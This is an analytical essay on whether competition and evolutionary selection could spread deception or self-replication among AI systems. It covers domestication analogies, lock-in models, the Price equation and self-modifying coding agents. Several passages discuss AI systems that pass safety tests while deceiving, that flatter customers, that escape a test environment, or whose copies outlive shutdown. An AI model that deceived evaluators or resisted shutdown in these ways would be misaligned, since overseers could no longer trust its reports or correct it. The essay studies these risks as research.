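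These cases refute the general claim that competition makes technologies more dangerous. But they depend on customers, courts or regulators being able to see the harm and trace it to whoever caused it. A plane crash is hard to miss, whereas a customer who receives a confident false answer may never find out, and may even prefer it to an honest "I don't know". Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque, but they don't think either difference creates selection for selfishness. That seems right for an instinct for self-preservation, but is much less clear for deception that pleases customers.

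The dispute continued in 2026, when Müller and colleagues criticised the domestication analogy in their paper on evolvable AI. One of their objections was that it assumes a central breeder, whereas anyone can copy and modify an openly downloadable model. Boudry replied that selection by many people is still breeding. He argued that thousands of people with different tastes produced the many kinds of dog, so varied selectors should make it less likely that one selfish type takes over everywhere. He developed this reply in an essay, a version of which appeared in the magazine Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and then condensed it into a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Domesticated, not feral*.

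His reply works if the breeders' tastes differ. Dog owners wanted herders, hunters and lapdogs, and few lost their livelihoods to people with other kinds of dog. But AI companies all need revenue, so a trait that helps sell a coding assistant, a tutor and a companion app can spread through all three markets, even if the companies have nothing else in common.

Boudry accepts that people may select AI systems for addictiveness or for attack. He compares this with tobacco companies designing cigarettes for maximum appeal, and he blames the companies' wish for profit rather than blind evolution. But the limit argument depends only on whether the trait spreads, not on whether evolution or the profit motive is to blame. The comparison suggests that a product can harm the people who choose it even when humans fully control its reproduction.

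"Control" could mean that a developer is able to stop a model being copied, or that it can also do so without putting itself at a serious disadvantage. Boudry and Friederich give good evidence that developers have the first kind of control. The second depends on how much a cautious choice would set the developer back and on whether rivals have to make the same choice.

### Selecting for honesty by its appearance

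Breeders can select only on what they can observe. A system that understands the selection criteria might behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Boudry and Friederich agree that such a system, if selfish, would try to subvert its own domestication, but they suspect the objection is circular because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For the process to be Darwinian, they say, systems would have to gradually become more selfish over many generations without provoking an effective response from their designers.

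The charge of circularity only partly succeeds. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during his test, which required only a heritable difference between behaviour inside the test and outside it, not a prior selfish motive. A better objection is that the argument needs many generations to pass without developers responding, because developers do keep changing their tests.

An invented example shows how far selection on appearances can go. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate systems, of which 900 are honest, 90 deceive clumsily and 10 deceive skilfully. A safety test passes 95% of the honest systems, 10% of the clumsy deceivers and 95% of the skilful ones, and the survivors' traits carry over to the next round. The share of deceivers falls from 10% to 2.1% after one round and 1.2% after two, then levels off at about 1.1% because the remaining deceivers pass as often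 as honest systems do.

So the test removes most of the deception and has no effect on the rest. It doesn't make skilful deceivers more common relative to honest systems. For that they need an advantage somewhere else, such as the market:

$$\text{relative growth per round} = \frac{\text{skilful deceivers' pass rate}}{\text{honest systems' pass rate}} \times \text{market advantage}$$

If customers adopt the skilful deceivers 5% more often, the deceivers outnumber honest systems after 93 rounds, or 31 years at one round every four months. With a 50% advantage, it takes 12 rounds, or four years. But if the developer improves the test so that it stops one in ten of the skilful deceivers that used to pass, those with the 5% advantage decline relative to honest systems, because their relative growth per round is $0.9 \times 1.05 = 0.945$. The developer can therefore use an unreliable test, provided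 it stops enough deceivers to outweigh their advantage with customers.

Müller and colleagues raise a different problem in their published reply to Boudry's letter: evaluation of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". They mean evaluators will judge outward behaviour, which they say limits how well rare catastrophic failures can be tested for. If a system fails dangerously once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 1% chance of catching it. At a hundred million uses a day, the same system would fail about a hundred times daily.

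Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way, and that they bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. This shows that selection on outward behaviour can produce a reliably tame animal, but it doesn't address rare failures. If a dog breeder overlooks a rare streak of viciousness, a few people may be bitten, but the result isn't catastrophic. Boudry and Friederich's own paper also includes evidence for the other side, since potato breeders sometimes found that a new variety had turned poisonous.

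Boudry also disputes the claim by Müller and colleagues that breeding AI systems for cognitive ability weakens human control. He points out that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. This shows that ability in one domain needn't bring a drive to dominate. But it is weak evidence about systems that can write software, persuade people or recognise when they are being tested, because those abilities can directly affect whether their overseers stay in control.

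### Whether a deployed model has a stake in spreading

Boudry's most basic disagreement with Müller and colleagues is about the word "deception". In biology, he says, deception benefits the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving anything, but its genes become more common if the markings work. A language model already in use gains nothing comparable, because fooling the person it is talking to doesn't affect whether it gets copied. He thinks apparent deception in such models is imitation of human writing, as when a model placed in a story about a rogue AI continues the story.

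He draws here on *The Resource Frame* (2026) by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures, training procedures and training data. Developers keep whatever improves performance on a task, and the survival of an individual system isn't part of the objective. Even a poor intermediate state of a network provides information about how to improve it, whereas an animal that dies without offspring contributes nothing further. A deployed "system" may also consist of dozens of models, each run only briefly, which makes it hard to say what would be trying to survive.

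This is a good argument against expecting training alone to produce an animal's survival instinct, but a weaker one against expecting deception to spread as a trait. Boudry's example concerns a gene rather than an individual moth, so the fair comparison is with a model's lineage, not one running copy. If flattery keeps customers, the developer has a reason to reuse the data and methods that produced it, which makes the next model more likely to flatter. This is the kind of feedback loop Boudry requires, even though no single model benefits.

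Boudry's earlier essay relies on such a loop. In it, he says that deceptive behaviour seems to *lower* an AI system's fitness, because companies respond by retraining against it. If so, deceptiveness does affect what gets passed on. The direction of the effect is still an open question, but deception that embarrasses the company probably lowers fitness, while some deception that nobody notices probably raises it.

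Drexler would accept much of this. He worries about AI systems evolving towards "pleasing humans" in ways that harm people's judgement and values, and he compares them to social media feeds optimised for engagement. He also says that models can learn goal-directed behaviour from human text, and that self-preserving behaviour could arise from reinforcement learning and companies' pursuit of profit, among other sources. He thinks developers can address these risks because they come from particular design choices.

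Drexler also claims that his opponents bear the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI would be dangerously autonomous, while he need only show that some capable designs stay under control. But Hendrycks's argument is about which designs win once both kinds exist, so showing that safe designs are possible does not settle it. Drexler's preferred arrangement, in which AI systems propose and evaluate plans and people decide among them, answers the competitive argument only if organisations that use it can keep up with those that let the AI decide.

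### If some systems do escape

Boudry thinks that self-replicating AI will probably get loose eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race rather than the end of the world. Defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without a real catastrophe, parasites seldom wipe out their hosts, and well-behaved AI systems could help hunt the feral ones. One reader of his essay added that feral dogs still behave much more like pets than like wolves, so escaped AI systems might keep some of their bred-in docility.

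The record of computer viruses offers limited comfort, because it is mainly evidence that human defenders can keep up with human attackers. Boudry and Friederich had classed most viruses of this kind as marginal cases of evolution because they multiply without varying. Parasites also need their hosts, and it isn't clear how long AI systems would need us. Boudry himself mentions that early humans drove several large animal species to extinction, an exception to the reassuring pattern. He attributes the extinctions to the gap in intelligence, and expects domesticated AI systems to prevent a similar gap from opening.

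Despite their disagreement, the two sides are close on policy. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle and want to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this principle leaves out the harm of forgoing a technology, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified rice. But he too supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

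### Signs that control is slipping

To recognize a loss of control over copying, Rana and Singh propose checking five properties of any deployment: whether agents can launch copies, whether their prompts, memories or tools persist in those copies, whether anything modifies what persists, whether some variants do better than others, and whether the agents can reach outside resources such as cloud computing. They would also require developers to keep lineage records so that investigators could trace where a variant came from.

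A self-copying program has the first property but may lack the others. A reader of Boudry's second essay cited the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 as evidence that the line between domesticated and feral had collapsed. Escaping from a test environment is a serious failure of control, but to become a feral population, the agents would also have to leave copies that persisted, varied and spread at different rates.

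Several observations would be more telling:

- Copies keep running after the developer has withdrawn the model and tried to shut them down, and each clean-up removes a smaller fraction than the last.
- Instructions or stored notes spread from agent to agent, and the lineage records don't show anyone deciding to pass them on.
- Deception falls from release to release in safety tests but stays level or rises in audits of ordinary use. This would suggest that developers are selecting for the appearance of honesty, even if they still approve every copy.
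- Developers repeatedly drop a release requirement soon after a rival ships without it. They would still control reproduction in the biologist's sense, but competition would be choosing the criteria.

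## The case that the path matters more than the end point

Even if competition does determine the criteria and slightly favours deceptive systems, they could still fail to take over. Whatever spread first might be too well established to dislodge, or the market might change before a small advantage added up. *Path dependence* means that the final outcome depends on the starting point or early events, not only on the payoffs. *Lock-in* is the extreme case, in which a state has become so hard to leave that later pressure no longer changes it.

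### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how lock-in can arise even when every buyer chooses sensibly. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time, choose a technology and keep it. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. But both technologies improve with use, so each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

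For example, suppose a customer who prefers A gets 10 from A and 7.5 from B, plus 1 for every earlier adopter of whichever they pick. For a customer who prefers B, the 10 and the 7.5 are swapped. If the first two customers took A, a third who prefers B still picks B, because 10 beats 9.5. If the first three took A, a fourth who prefers B picks A, because 10.5 beats 10. From then on everyone picks A, and its lead only grows. So the same six customers can produce quite different markets depending on the order in which they arrive:

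| Natural preferences, in order of arrival | What they pick | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, B, B, B | A, A, A, A, A, A | Lock-in to A |
| B, B, B, A, A, A | B, B, B, B, B, B | Lock-in to B |
| A, B, A, B, A, B | A, B, A, B, A, B | Still open |

If customers arrive in random order, one technology gets a decisive lead of three after nine customers on average. Nobody can predict which one it will be, and a small subsidy to the loser soon stops working.

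The winner can also be the worse technology. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, discuss an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. B improves faster with use, and with more than thirty adopters it would be better for everyone. But the first adopter picks A, which gives the second even more reason to pick it, and no one adopts B.

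How far history can override an advantage depends on how strong the bandwagon is. If a share $p$ of customers naturally prefer A, and a lead of $k$ is decisive for either side, a general formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, reduces to

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

Suppose 60% of customers prefer A, a deceptive AI system, to B, an honest one. If a lead of three customers is decisive, A wins 77% of the time, so B still has a decent chance. If the lead has to be ten, A wins 98% of the time.

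This holds only if technologies become more attractive with use. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur showed that with constant or diminishing returns, early events average out and the market approaches a predictable split. Two technologies can also coexist if the improvements from use eventually stop.

AI development probably has some increasing returns, because companies learn from their users and reuse what they build. Compatibility can also create increasing returns. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it. But Arthur assumes that customers never switch, whereas many customers of AI companies can change models fairly easily.

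### The QWERTY dispute

Modeling lock-in is much easier than finding a clear case of it. The most famous candidate is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to a typewriter that Christopher Sholes developed around 1870. Its typebars tended to jam when struck in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce the jams. The industry settled on this layout in the mid-1890s, even though better mechanisms had by then removed the reason for it.

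David's explanation is that touch typing had started on QWERTY machines. Employers wanted machines typists could already use, and typists wanted to learn the layout employers already had. Retraining typists was expensive and changing a machine's layout was cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists.

David concluded that competition had settled on "the wrong system". The main evidence was a US Navy experiment from the 1940s with a rival keyboard layout by August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey. Retraining typists on it reportedly paid for itself within ten days.

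In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's layout and gave 18 others more training on QWERTY, and it reported speed gains of 75% and 28%, respectively. But it compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak group, and the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY group, which hid much of the QWERTY group's improvement. Dvorak, who held the patent on his layout, apparently ran the experiment himself. Liebowitz and Margolis retold the case in less detail in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for the magazine Reason.

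A more careful government study in the 1950s found that ten typists needed well over 25 days of training on Dvorak's layout, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than a matched group who practised on QWERTY.

Galbraith and Kay (2025) continue the dispute in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, arguing that QWERTY was a clever design rather than a historical accident. They report that consecutive letters in the text of a Mark Twain book would have used neighbouring typebars 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. So QWERTY was excellent at avoiding such pairs, which are no longer a problem for typewriters.

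I think QWERTY shows that an early choice can outlast its original purpose by more than a century, but not that it can survive competition from a clearly better rival.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three kinds of path dependence. The first is harmless persistence, such as parting your hair on the left for life because you once happened to. The second is a choice that turns out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen, and the third is a mistake that people could have avoided. They think the first two are common and the third is hard to find. If honest and deceptive AI systems were equally competitive, harmless persistence would be enough to keep honest ones in place. But the limit argument assumes that deceptive systems compete better, so honest systems would have to keep their place despite being less competitive.

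Liebowitz and Margolis also describe how the owner of a superior rival product can break into a locked-in market by paying the first customers to adopt it and recovering the cost from later ones. An AI company with a deceptive but much more profitable system could do the same. Market lock-in therefore probably protects honest systems from a small commercial disadvantage but not a large one.

### A small corner of the possible designs

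The cost of training is a more ordinary source of path dependence. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they reuse much of what went into their previous one. Smaller developers often imitate frontier models or train on their output. So companies will probably try only a small fraction of the designs possible at a given level of ability, and the first superhuman AI system is likely to be a recognisable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT.

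An AI agent, such as Carlsmith's locust, can't outcompete others unless somebody builds it. Ruthless agents might well win if someone drew many highly intelligent agents at random from all possible designs and made them compete for scarce resources, but nobody is doing that.

This is a good reply to arguments that rely on some conceivable competitor, but it is weaker against arguments about deception, which doesn't require an exotic design. Two versions of the same model, trained with slightly different rewards, might differ in how readily they mislead people. A flaw in one influential model can also turn up in many later models descended from it.

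The cost barrier also applies only to the models. Anyone can write new instructions for an agent, and instructions that lead agents to pass them on could spread like a virus, even among agents that run on cheap models.

### How long selection takes

Galbraith and Kay note that something can look locked in when it is really just changing slowly. A simple calculation shows how slow selection can be. Suppose a type's odds, meaning its share divided by everyone else's, grow by a factor of $1+s$ each generation. To go from 1% to 99% of the population, its odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, which is a 9,801-fold increase. The number of generations is therefore

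$$n = \frac{\ln 9801}{\ln(1+s)}$$

How long this takes depends on what is being copied. The table uses assumed generation times of four months for frontier models and ten minutes for prompts.

| Advantage per generation ($s$) | Generations | Frontier models | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 308 years | 6.4 days |
| 10% | 96 | 32 years | 16 hours |
| 50% | 23 | 8 years | 4 hours |

With a 1% advantage, the market would have to reward the same trait in frontier models for three centuries. That is hard to believe, especially since, as Assadi points out, rapid technological change interrupts selection. A temporary reversal also more than cancels an earlier gain of the same percentage. If a trait's odds rise by 10% in one generation and fall by 10% in the next, they end up 1% lower than they started, because $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$.

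For prompts, payoffs need to stay the same for only a few hours or days, which seems quite likely. Developers could interrupt the process by wiping the agents' stored instructions, but this works only if the harmful type's advantage is small. Suppose they wipe the instructions every 24 hours, or 144 generations, and a harmful type starts each day at 1% of the population. With a 1% advantage per generation, it reaches only about 4% before the next wipe. With a 10% advantage, it takes over within 16 hours.

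Long-run reasoning is therefore much more plausible for the instructions agents pass to each other than for the models they run on. The exception is a trait with a very large advantage, which could become dominant among frontier models within a decade.

### Institutions that could stop selection

Slow selection only delays the end point, but advanced AI might stop selection altogether. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that it will become possible to stabilise many features of society for millions or even trillions of years. They contrast this with other accounts of the very long run, including a Darwinian one in which intelligent life spreads through space and evolves towards maximal reproduction. Society could stabilise in many different forms, so early events would determine which form lasts.

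Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. An institution run by AGI systems could store its goals in a digital mind. Whenever it faced a new situation, it could start up an unaltered copy of that mind and ask what to do. It could also keep several copies and follow the majority. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of being corrupted, most of the copies would be corrupted in about one in 3,400 cases with three copies, and about one in 100,000 with five. Such an institution would have very little variation for selection to act on.

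The argument is weaker on learning. AI systems that act in the world have to learn about it, and this might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting the systems to a tested state and having less exposed copies supervise them. An institution that was still worried could halt progress in philosophy, or even in technology.

The institution would also have to deal with competitors. If it already dominated the world militarily and economically, it could forbid rival AI systems, so its own systems wouldn't need to be competitive. This would remove the pressure that Hendrycks's argument depends on, but only after somebody had achieved such dominance and learned to give AI systems the intended goals.

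Finnveden and colleagues mainly claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They grant that one could also reasonably argue for the Darwinian end point.

The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He thinks events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have effects lasting a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future. Some of the ways this could happen would give people more control over that future. AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, rulers could live forever, and people could choose their descendants' values or permanently fix their own. He imagines a Stalin who could fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

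Other mechanisms would remove the usual causes of change. Once there was little left to invent, new technology would stop upsetting the balance of power. If one country or person controlled the world, competition might cease. And if defence became much easier than attack, rivals could coexist without being able to displace each other.

In a shorter article, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion (a period of extremely rapid AI progress) starts within ten years. If it does, he expects many of these mechanisms to arrive in quick succession.

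The outcome would then depend on whether selection spreads a trait before lock-in occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that permanent lock-in has a 1% chance of happening each year. A trait that needs 308 years to take over has about a 5% chance of doing so before lock-in, compared with 72% for a trait that needs 32 years and 92% for one that needs 8 years. An intelligence explosion would probably bring lock-in sooner, but it would probably also speed up selection by shortening the time between generations of AI systems.

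### Whether the obstacles last

Defenders of the limit argument can reply that a small, steady pressure outlasts any temporary obstacle. A barrier to selection with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century but only a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years.

MacAskill calls his answer "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who have secured power for ten years can use that time to secure it for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. This works if their risk of losing power falls fast enough. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, and keeps halving. Their chance of never losing power is then about 81%. If the risk instead stays at 10%, they are certain to lose power eventually.

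History offers little support for risks that keep falling like this. Finnveden and colleagues reply that past regimes fell to foreign intervention, succession problems, new technology or rebellion, and that AGI could help a dominant institution prevent all of these. Their reply is a reason not to treat the historical record as decisive, but it isn't evidence that any institution would succeed.

Even successful lock-in can preserve bad traits as easily as good ones. MacAskill expects people who become global dictators to be more sadistic and narcissistic than average, and he worries that designing future beings would entrench the moral errors of the time. If developers had been selecting for systems that appear honest, lock-in could make skilful deception permanent. So even someone who rejects the long-run prediction has a reason to prepare for deceptive systems before lock-in.

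Competition could also resume wherever nobody has stopped it. A reader of MacAskill's shorter article asked whether natural selection would continue among several long-lived AI institutions with conflicting values. Strong defences would prevent them from conquering each other, but selection needs only a difference in growth rates, as with Lewontin's bacteria. An institution that settled empty star systems faster than its rivals would end up with a larger share of them, and if defence stayed easy, it could keep that share indefinitely. A dominant institution could prevent this only by stopping everyone else from leaving to settle space, and Finnveden and colleagues list this as one of the things it might need surveillance to do.

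## Does selection have to favour the fittest type?

Even if nothing interrupts selection, the type with the highest fitness today may not prevail, because its successors may differ from it. An institution that settles star systems faster than its rivals may lose its lead if its settlements expand more slowly than it did. The same can happen in AI development when copying includes redesign, because a system may produce many successors that are less fit.

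### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s separates the effect of differing success from the effect of imperfect copying. Suppose type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of the population and each member leaves $f_i$ copies. Let $z_i$ be the type's score on some trait, such as how often it deceives, and let $z_i'$ be the average score of its copies. After one generation, a fraction $x_i f_i/\bar{f}$ of the population descends from type $i$, where $\bar{f}$ is mean fitness. The average score therefore changes by

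$$\Delta\bar{z} = \sum_i x_i\frac{f_i}{\bar{f}}\,z_i' - \sum_i x_i z_i$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_i x_i (f_i/\bar{f})\,z_i$ gives the Price equation:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,z)}{\bar{f}}}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\sum_i x_i\frac{f_i}{\bar{f}}\,(z_i' - z_i)}_{\text{transmission}}$$

The selection term is positive if types with high scores leave more copies. The transmission term is the average difference between copies and their parents. In Brandon's example of the twelve individuals, we can score the rich 3, the middle group 2 and the poor 1. Selection then raises average wealth by a third of a point, and transmission lowers it by the same amount.

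A trait can also spread through transmission alone. If each revision of an agent tended to make it slightly more deceptive, deception would increase even if honest and deceptive agents left equally many copies. This is *mutation bias*, a tendency of the copying step to push a trait in one direction. Because the selection term is a covariance, a trait that does not raise fitness can also spread if it tends to occur in the same agents as one that does. Experiments with language-model agents can test whether this happens.

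Ronald Fisher's *fundamental theorem of natural selection*, from 1930, covers the special case in which the trait is fitness itself and every copy is perfect. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, and the transmission term disappears:

$$\Delta\bar{f} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar{f}} \ge 0$$

If each type's fitness is fixed, selection raises mean fitness until only the fittest of the original types remain. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, fitness isn't fixed, so selection can lower the average payoff.

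Imperfect copying also removes the guarantee. Suppose half the population leaves one copy each and the other half leaves two. Mean fitness is 1.5 and its variance is 0.25, so with perfect copying the mean rises by $0.25/1.5$, to about 1.67. But if a quarter of the fitter type's copies turn out as the less fit type, the population stays half and half forever and the mean stays at 1.5. If more than a quarter do, mean fitness falls.

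### Survival of the flattest

The effect of imperfect copying depends on how much damage a typical change does. Biologists often picture designs as points on a map, with fitness as the height of the ground. A design on a narrow peak does very well, but small changes to it are disastrous, whereas small changes to a design on a broad hill hardly matter.

Harris works this out for bell-shaped peaks. Let $f_{max}$ be a peak's height, $d$ the number of traits that vary, and $\nu$ the variance of mutations divided by the square of the peak's width. A population living on the peak eventually grows each generation by a factor of

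$$\lambda = f_{max}\left(\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\nu}{4}}-\sqrt{\tfrac{\nu}{4}}\right)^{d}$$

The table compares a peak of height 10 with one that is half as high but ten times as wide.

| Traits that vary ($d$) | Height 10, $\nu = 1$ | Height 5, $\nu = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 3.0 |

With one trait, the population on the higher peak wins. With two, it loses to the population on the lower peak because so many of its offspring fall off the peak, and with ten it can't sustain itself. This effect is known as *survival of the flattest*.

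Which peak wins also depends on the mutation rate. With two varying traits and fixed peak widths, the higher peak wins as long as its $\nu$ is below about 0.63. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* describes such a crossover as a critical mutation rate, above which a population can no longer stay on the higher peak but can still stay on a flatter one.

*Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) tested the prediction on two populations of an animal virus. Among 1,000 individuals sampled from each, population A had the fittest but also a long tail of very unfit ones, while population B clustered around the middle. A won when the two competed under ordinary conditions. When the researchers added a chemical that causes mutations, A's advantage shrank as the dose increased, and B won above about 30 micrograms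 per millilitre. A second chemical shifted the contest towards B in the same way. The researchers also let mutations build up in 24 separate lines from each population, and estimated that the average harmful mutation was about seven times as damaging in A as in B.

Earlier work with self-copying computer programs had given the same result. In *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, programs adapted to low mutation rates competed against slower ones adapted to high rates, and the slower ones won once the mutation rate was high enough. But the effect isn't universal. In the simulations of *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks beat those on flat ones in every pairing but one, where the mutation rate was close to the highest the steep population could tolerate.

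The answer depends partly on how we define fitness. According to *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection*, resistance to mutation is a component of fitness, so at high mutation rates the flattest type is the fittest. That is a reasonable definition, but it makes fitness harder to observe, because we need to know how a system's copies will do as well as how many it leaves this year.

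Copying accuracy can evolve. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024) describes a population of 1,000 neural networks that evolved for 6,000 generations. Each network learned to classify handwritten digits and to copy its own 100-bit description. Its performance on the digits determined how many offspring it had. The offspring inherited the balance between the two tasks, and the mutation rate changed over the generations.

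So a deceptive trait in AI systems may not spread even if it has an advantage in today's market. Skilful deception might be a narrow peak if it depends on several abilities working together, so that a careless redesign exposes it. Agreeing with whatever the user says is simpler and would probably survive most redesigns. Nobody has measured how well either trait survives redesign.

### Harris's model of self-designing AI

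Harris's April 2026 model drops the assumption that changes are small and random. One redesign could produce a program quite unlike its parent, and the number of different programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Harris therefore places programs on an infinite tree. Each program has a fixed probability of designing each of its possible successors, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give its successors.

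Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. Suppose every program has exactly one possible successor, and fitness halves at each step, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on. The whole population moves through this sequence together, and its fitness tends to zero. Human control of computing power can't prevent the decline, because people can choose only among the designs that current programs produce, and here there is only one at each step.

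A capable AI might seem unlikely to keep designing worse successors. But Harris points out that a temporary drop in fitness could be a necessary step towards a later gain, so the successors' own successors matter too. He measures this with the *lineage exponent*. If $Z_n(s)$ is the size of program $n$'s lineage after $s$ generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

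A lineage's exponent is its average growth factor per generation in the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times the size of B's. After three generations, A's lineage has a size of 3 and B's has a size of 4. B's lineage stays larger from then on because its exponent is 2, while A's is 1.

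The relevant average is the geometric mean, which bad generations can lower sharply. A lineage whose fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an ordinary average of 2.5, but it only quadruples every two generations. Its geometric mean is therefore 2, and a lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2 will outgrow it.

When these exponents exist, a lineage with a lower exponent than the original program will see its share of the population fall to zero, even if the lineage is currently growing. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program is equally likely to design a better successor or a worse one. The first program has a fitness of 1, and its successors have 1.5 and 0.5. The next change is a quarter in either direction, the one after that an eighth, and so on. Because the steps keep halving, descendants of the 0.5 program can never reach 1, while descendants of the 1.5 program can approach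 2.

The better successor's lineage starts at 50% of the population and rises to 75%, 90% and 96% over the next three generations. The same then happens within that lineage. Any program with even one downward step in its ancestry has a ceiling below 2, so its lineage eventually dies out, and only the line that improved every time has lasting descendants.

Real self-improving systems show a similar gap between present performance and long-run success. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) studied coding agents that rewrite their own code. Two earlier systems chose which agents to develop further using scores that correlated only weakly, at between 0.27 and 0.44, with how well those agents' descendants did. A measure based on the success of an agent's whole lineage correlated at 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks. Choosing agents by this lineage measure produced a best agent that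 solved 56.7% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 53.3% and 50% for the two earlier systems.

The ability to improve programs can also depend on the underlying model. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a program called STOP that rewrites its own method for improving other programs. The rewritten method helped with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5.

### When fitness does reach its maximum

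A population can still lose its best designs if nothing preserves them. Harris first considers a fairly mild condition, that every program has at least a fixed probability $\eta$ of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. If the highest reachable fitness is $f^*$, the population's long-run growth factor is then at least $\eta f^*$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $f^* = 10$, this lower bound is only 1, and mean fitness may rise and fall forever.

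*AgentGA* (2026), which evolves solutions to coding tasks, suggests how often agents preserve or improve what they inherit. Of 2,156 new experiments, 53% beat the solution the agent started from and 44% were worse. The system kept each agent's best experiment, so the failures did little damage. But Harris's condition has to hold for every program, and in 206 runs nothing beat the starting solution.

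His stronger condition, *locking*, requires every program to have a probability of at least $\eta$ of producing a copy that has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. If reachable fitness is also bounded, mean fitness converges to $f^*$, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to $f^*$.

Suppose again that $\eta = 0.1$ and $f^* = 10$. At least a tenth of any unlocked program's successors are locked copies, so even an unlocked program with a fitness of 10 leaves at most 9 unlocked successors. A locked copy with a fitness of 9.5 leaves 9.5 locked copies of itself. Highly fit locked copies therefore outgrow all other programs, including those still redesigning themselves. The condition that guarantees maximum fitness also ensures that, in the long run, almost no programs are still improving.

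This guarantee is real but narrow. The maximum covers only designs that descendants of the first program can reach, so a different starting program may have a different maximum. Locking also works only if a copy's fitness stays the same. A locked copy of a 2024 language model would have the same abilities today but lower fitness, because hardly anyone would pay for it.

The bound on fitness also matters, because without it each new design can be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its immediate successors vastly outnumber the older locked copies. Suppose 10% of those successors are locked copies, 10% are the next breakthrough and 80% are useless. Almost 80% of the population can then be useless in every generation, even as mean fitness grows without limit.

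High fitness does not ensure safety either. Harris shows that if usefulness is bounded and depends smoothly on fitness, average usefulness converges to its value at maximum fitness. But if one bad program is enough to cause a catastrophe, a population in which nearly every program is excellent may still be very dangerous.

### How directed AI self-design is

Harris argues that AI evolution will differ radically from biological evolution because AI systems will design their successors deliberately. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested how deliberate the changes were in the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the earlier systems that Wang and colleagues compared with their own. This system usually shows a model a randomly chosen failure by an agent and has the model propose an improvement. If the failure guided the change, the change should fix that failure more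 often than the agent's other failures. Across 145 changes, the revised agents fixed 8.3% of the failures shown and 11.6% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

A typical change in the main run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. In a version without selection, where every working agent replaced its parent, the score started at 20% and never rose above 23.3% in 80 attempts. With selection, it reached 50%. In simulations of the process using changes whose average effect was zero, the median run reached 51%. In terms of the Price equation, selection could therefore have produced nearly all of the improvement, and transmission almost none.

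The system used OpenAI's o1, which is now about two years old, so newer models may design more purposefully. In He's experiments, showing a small open model the relevant failure raised its repair rate by 20 percentage points. Similarly, *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) reports that adding a model that predicts the effects of changes to its baseline system raised the median share of new agents passing a preliminary test from 5% to 45%.

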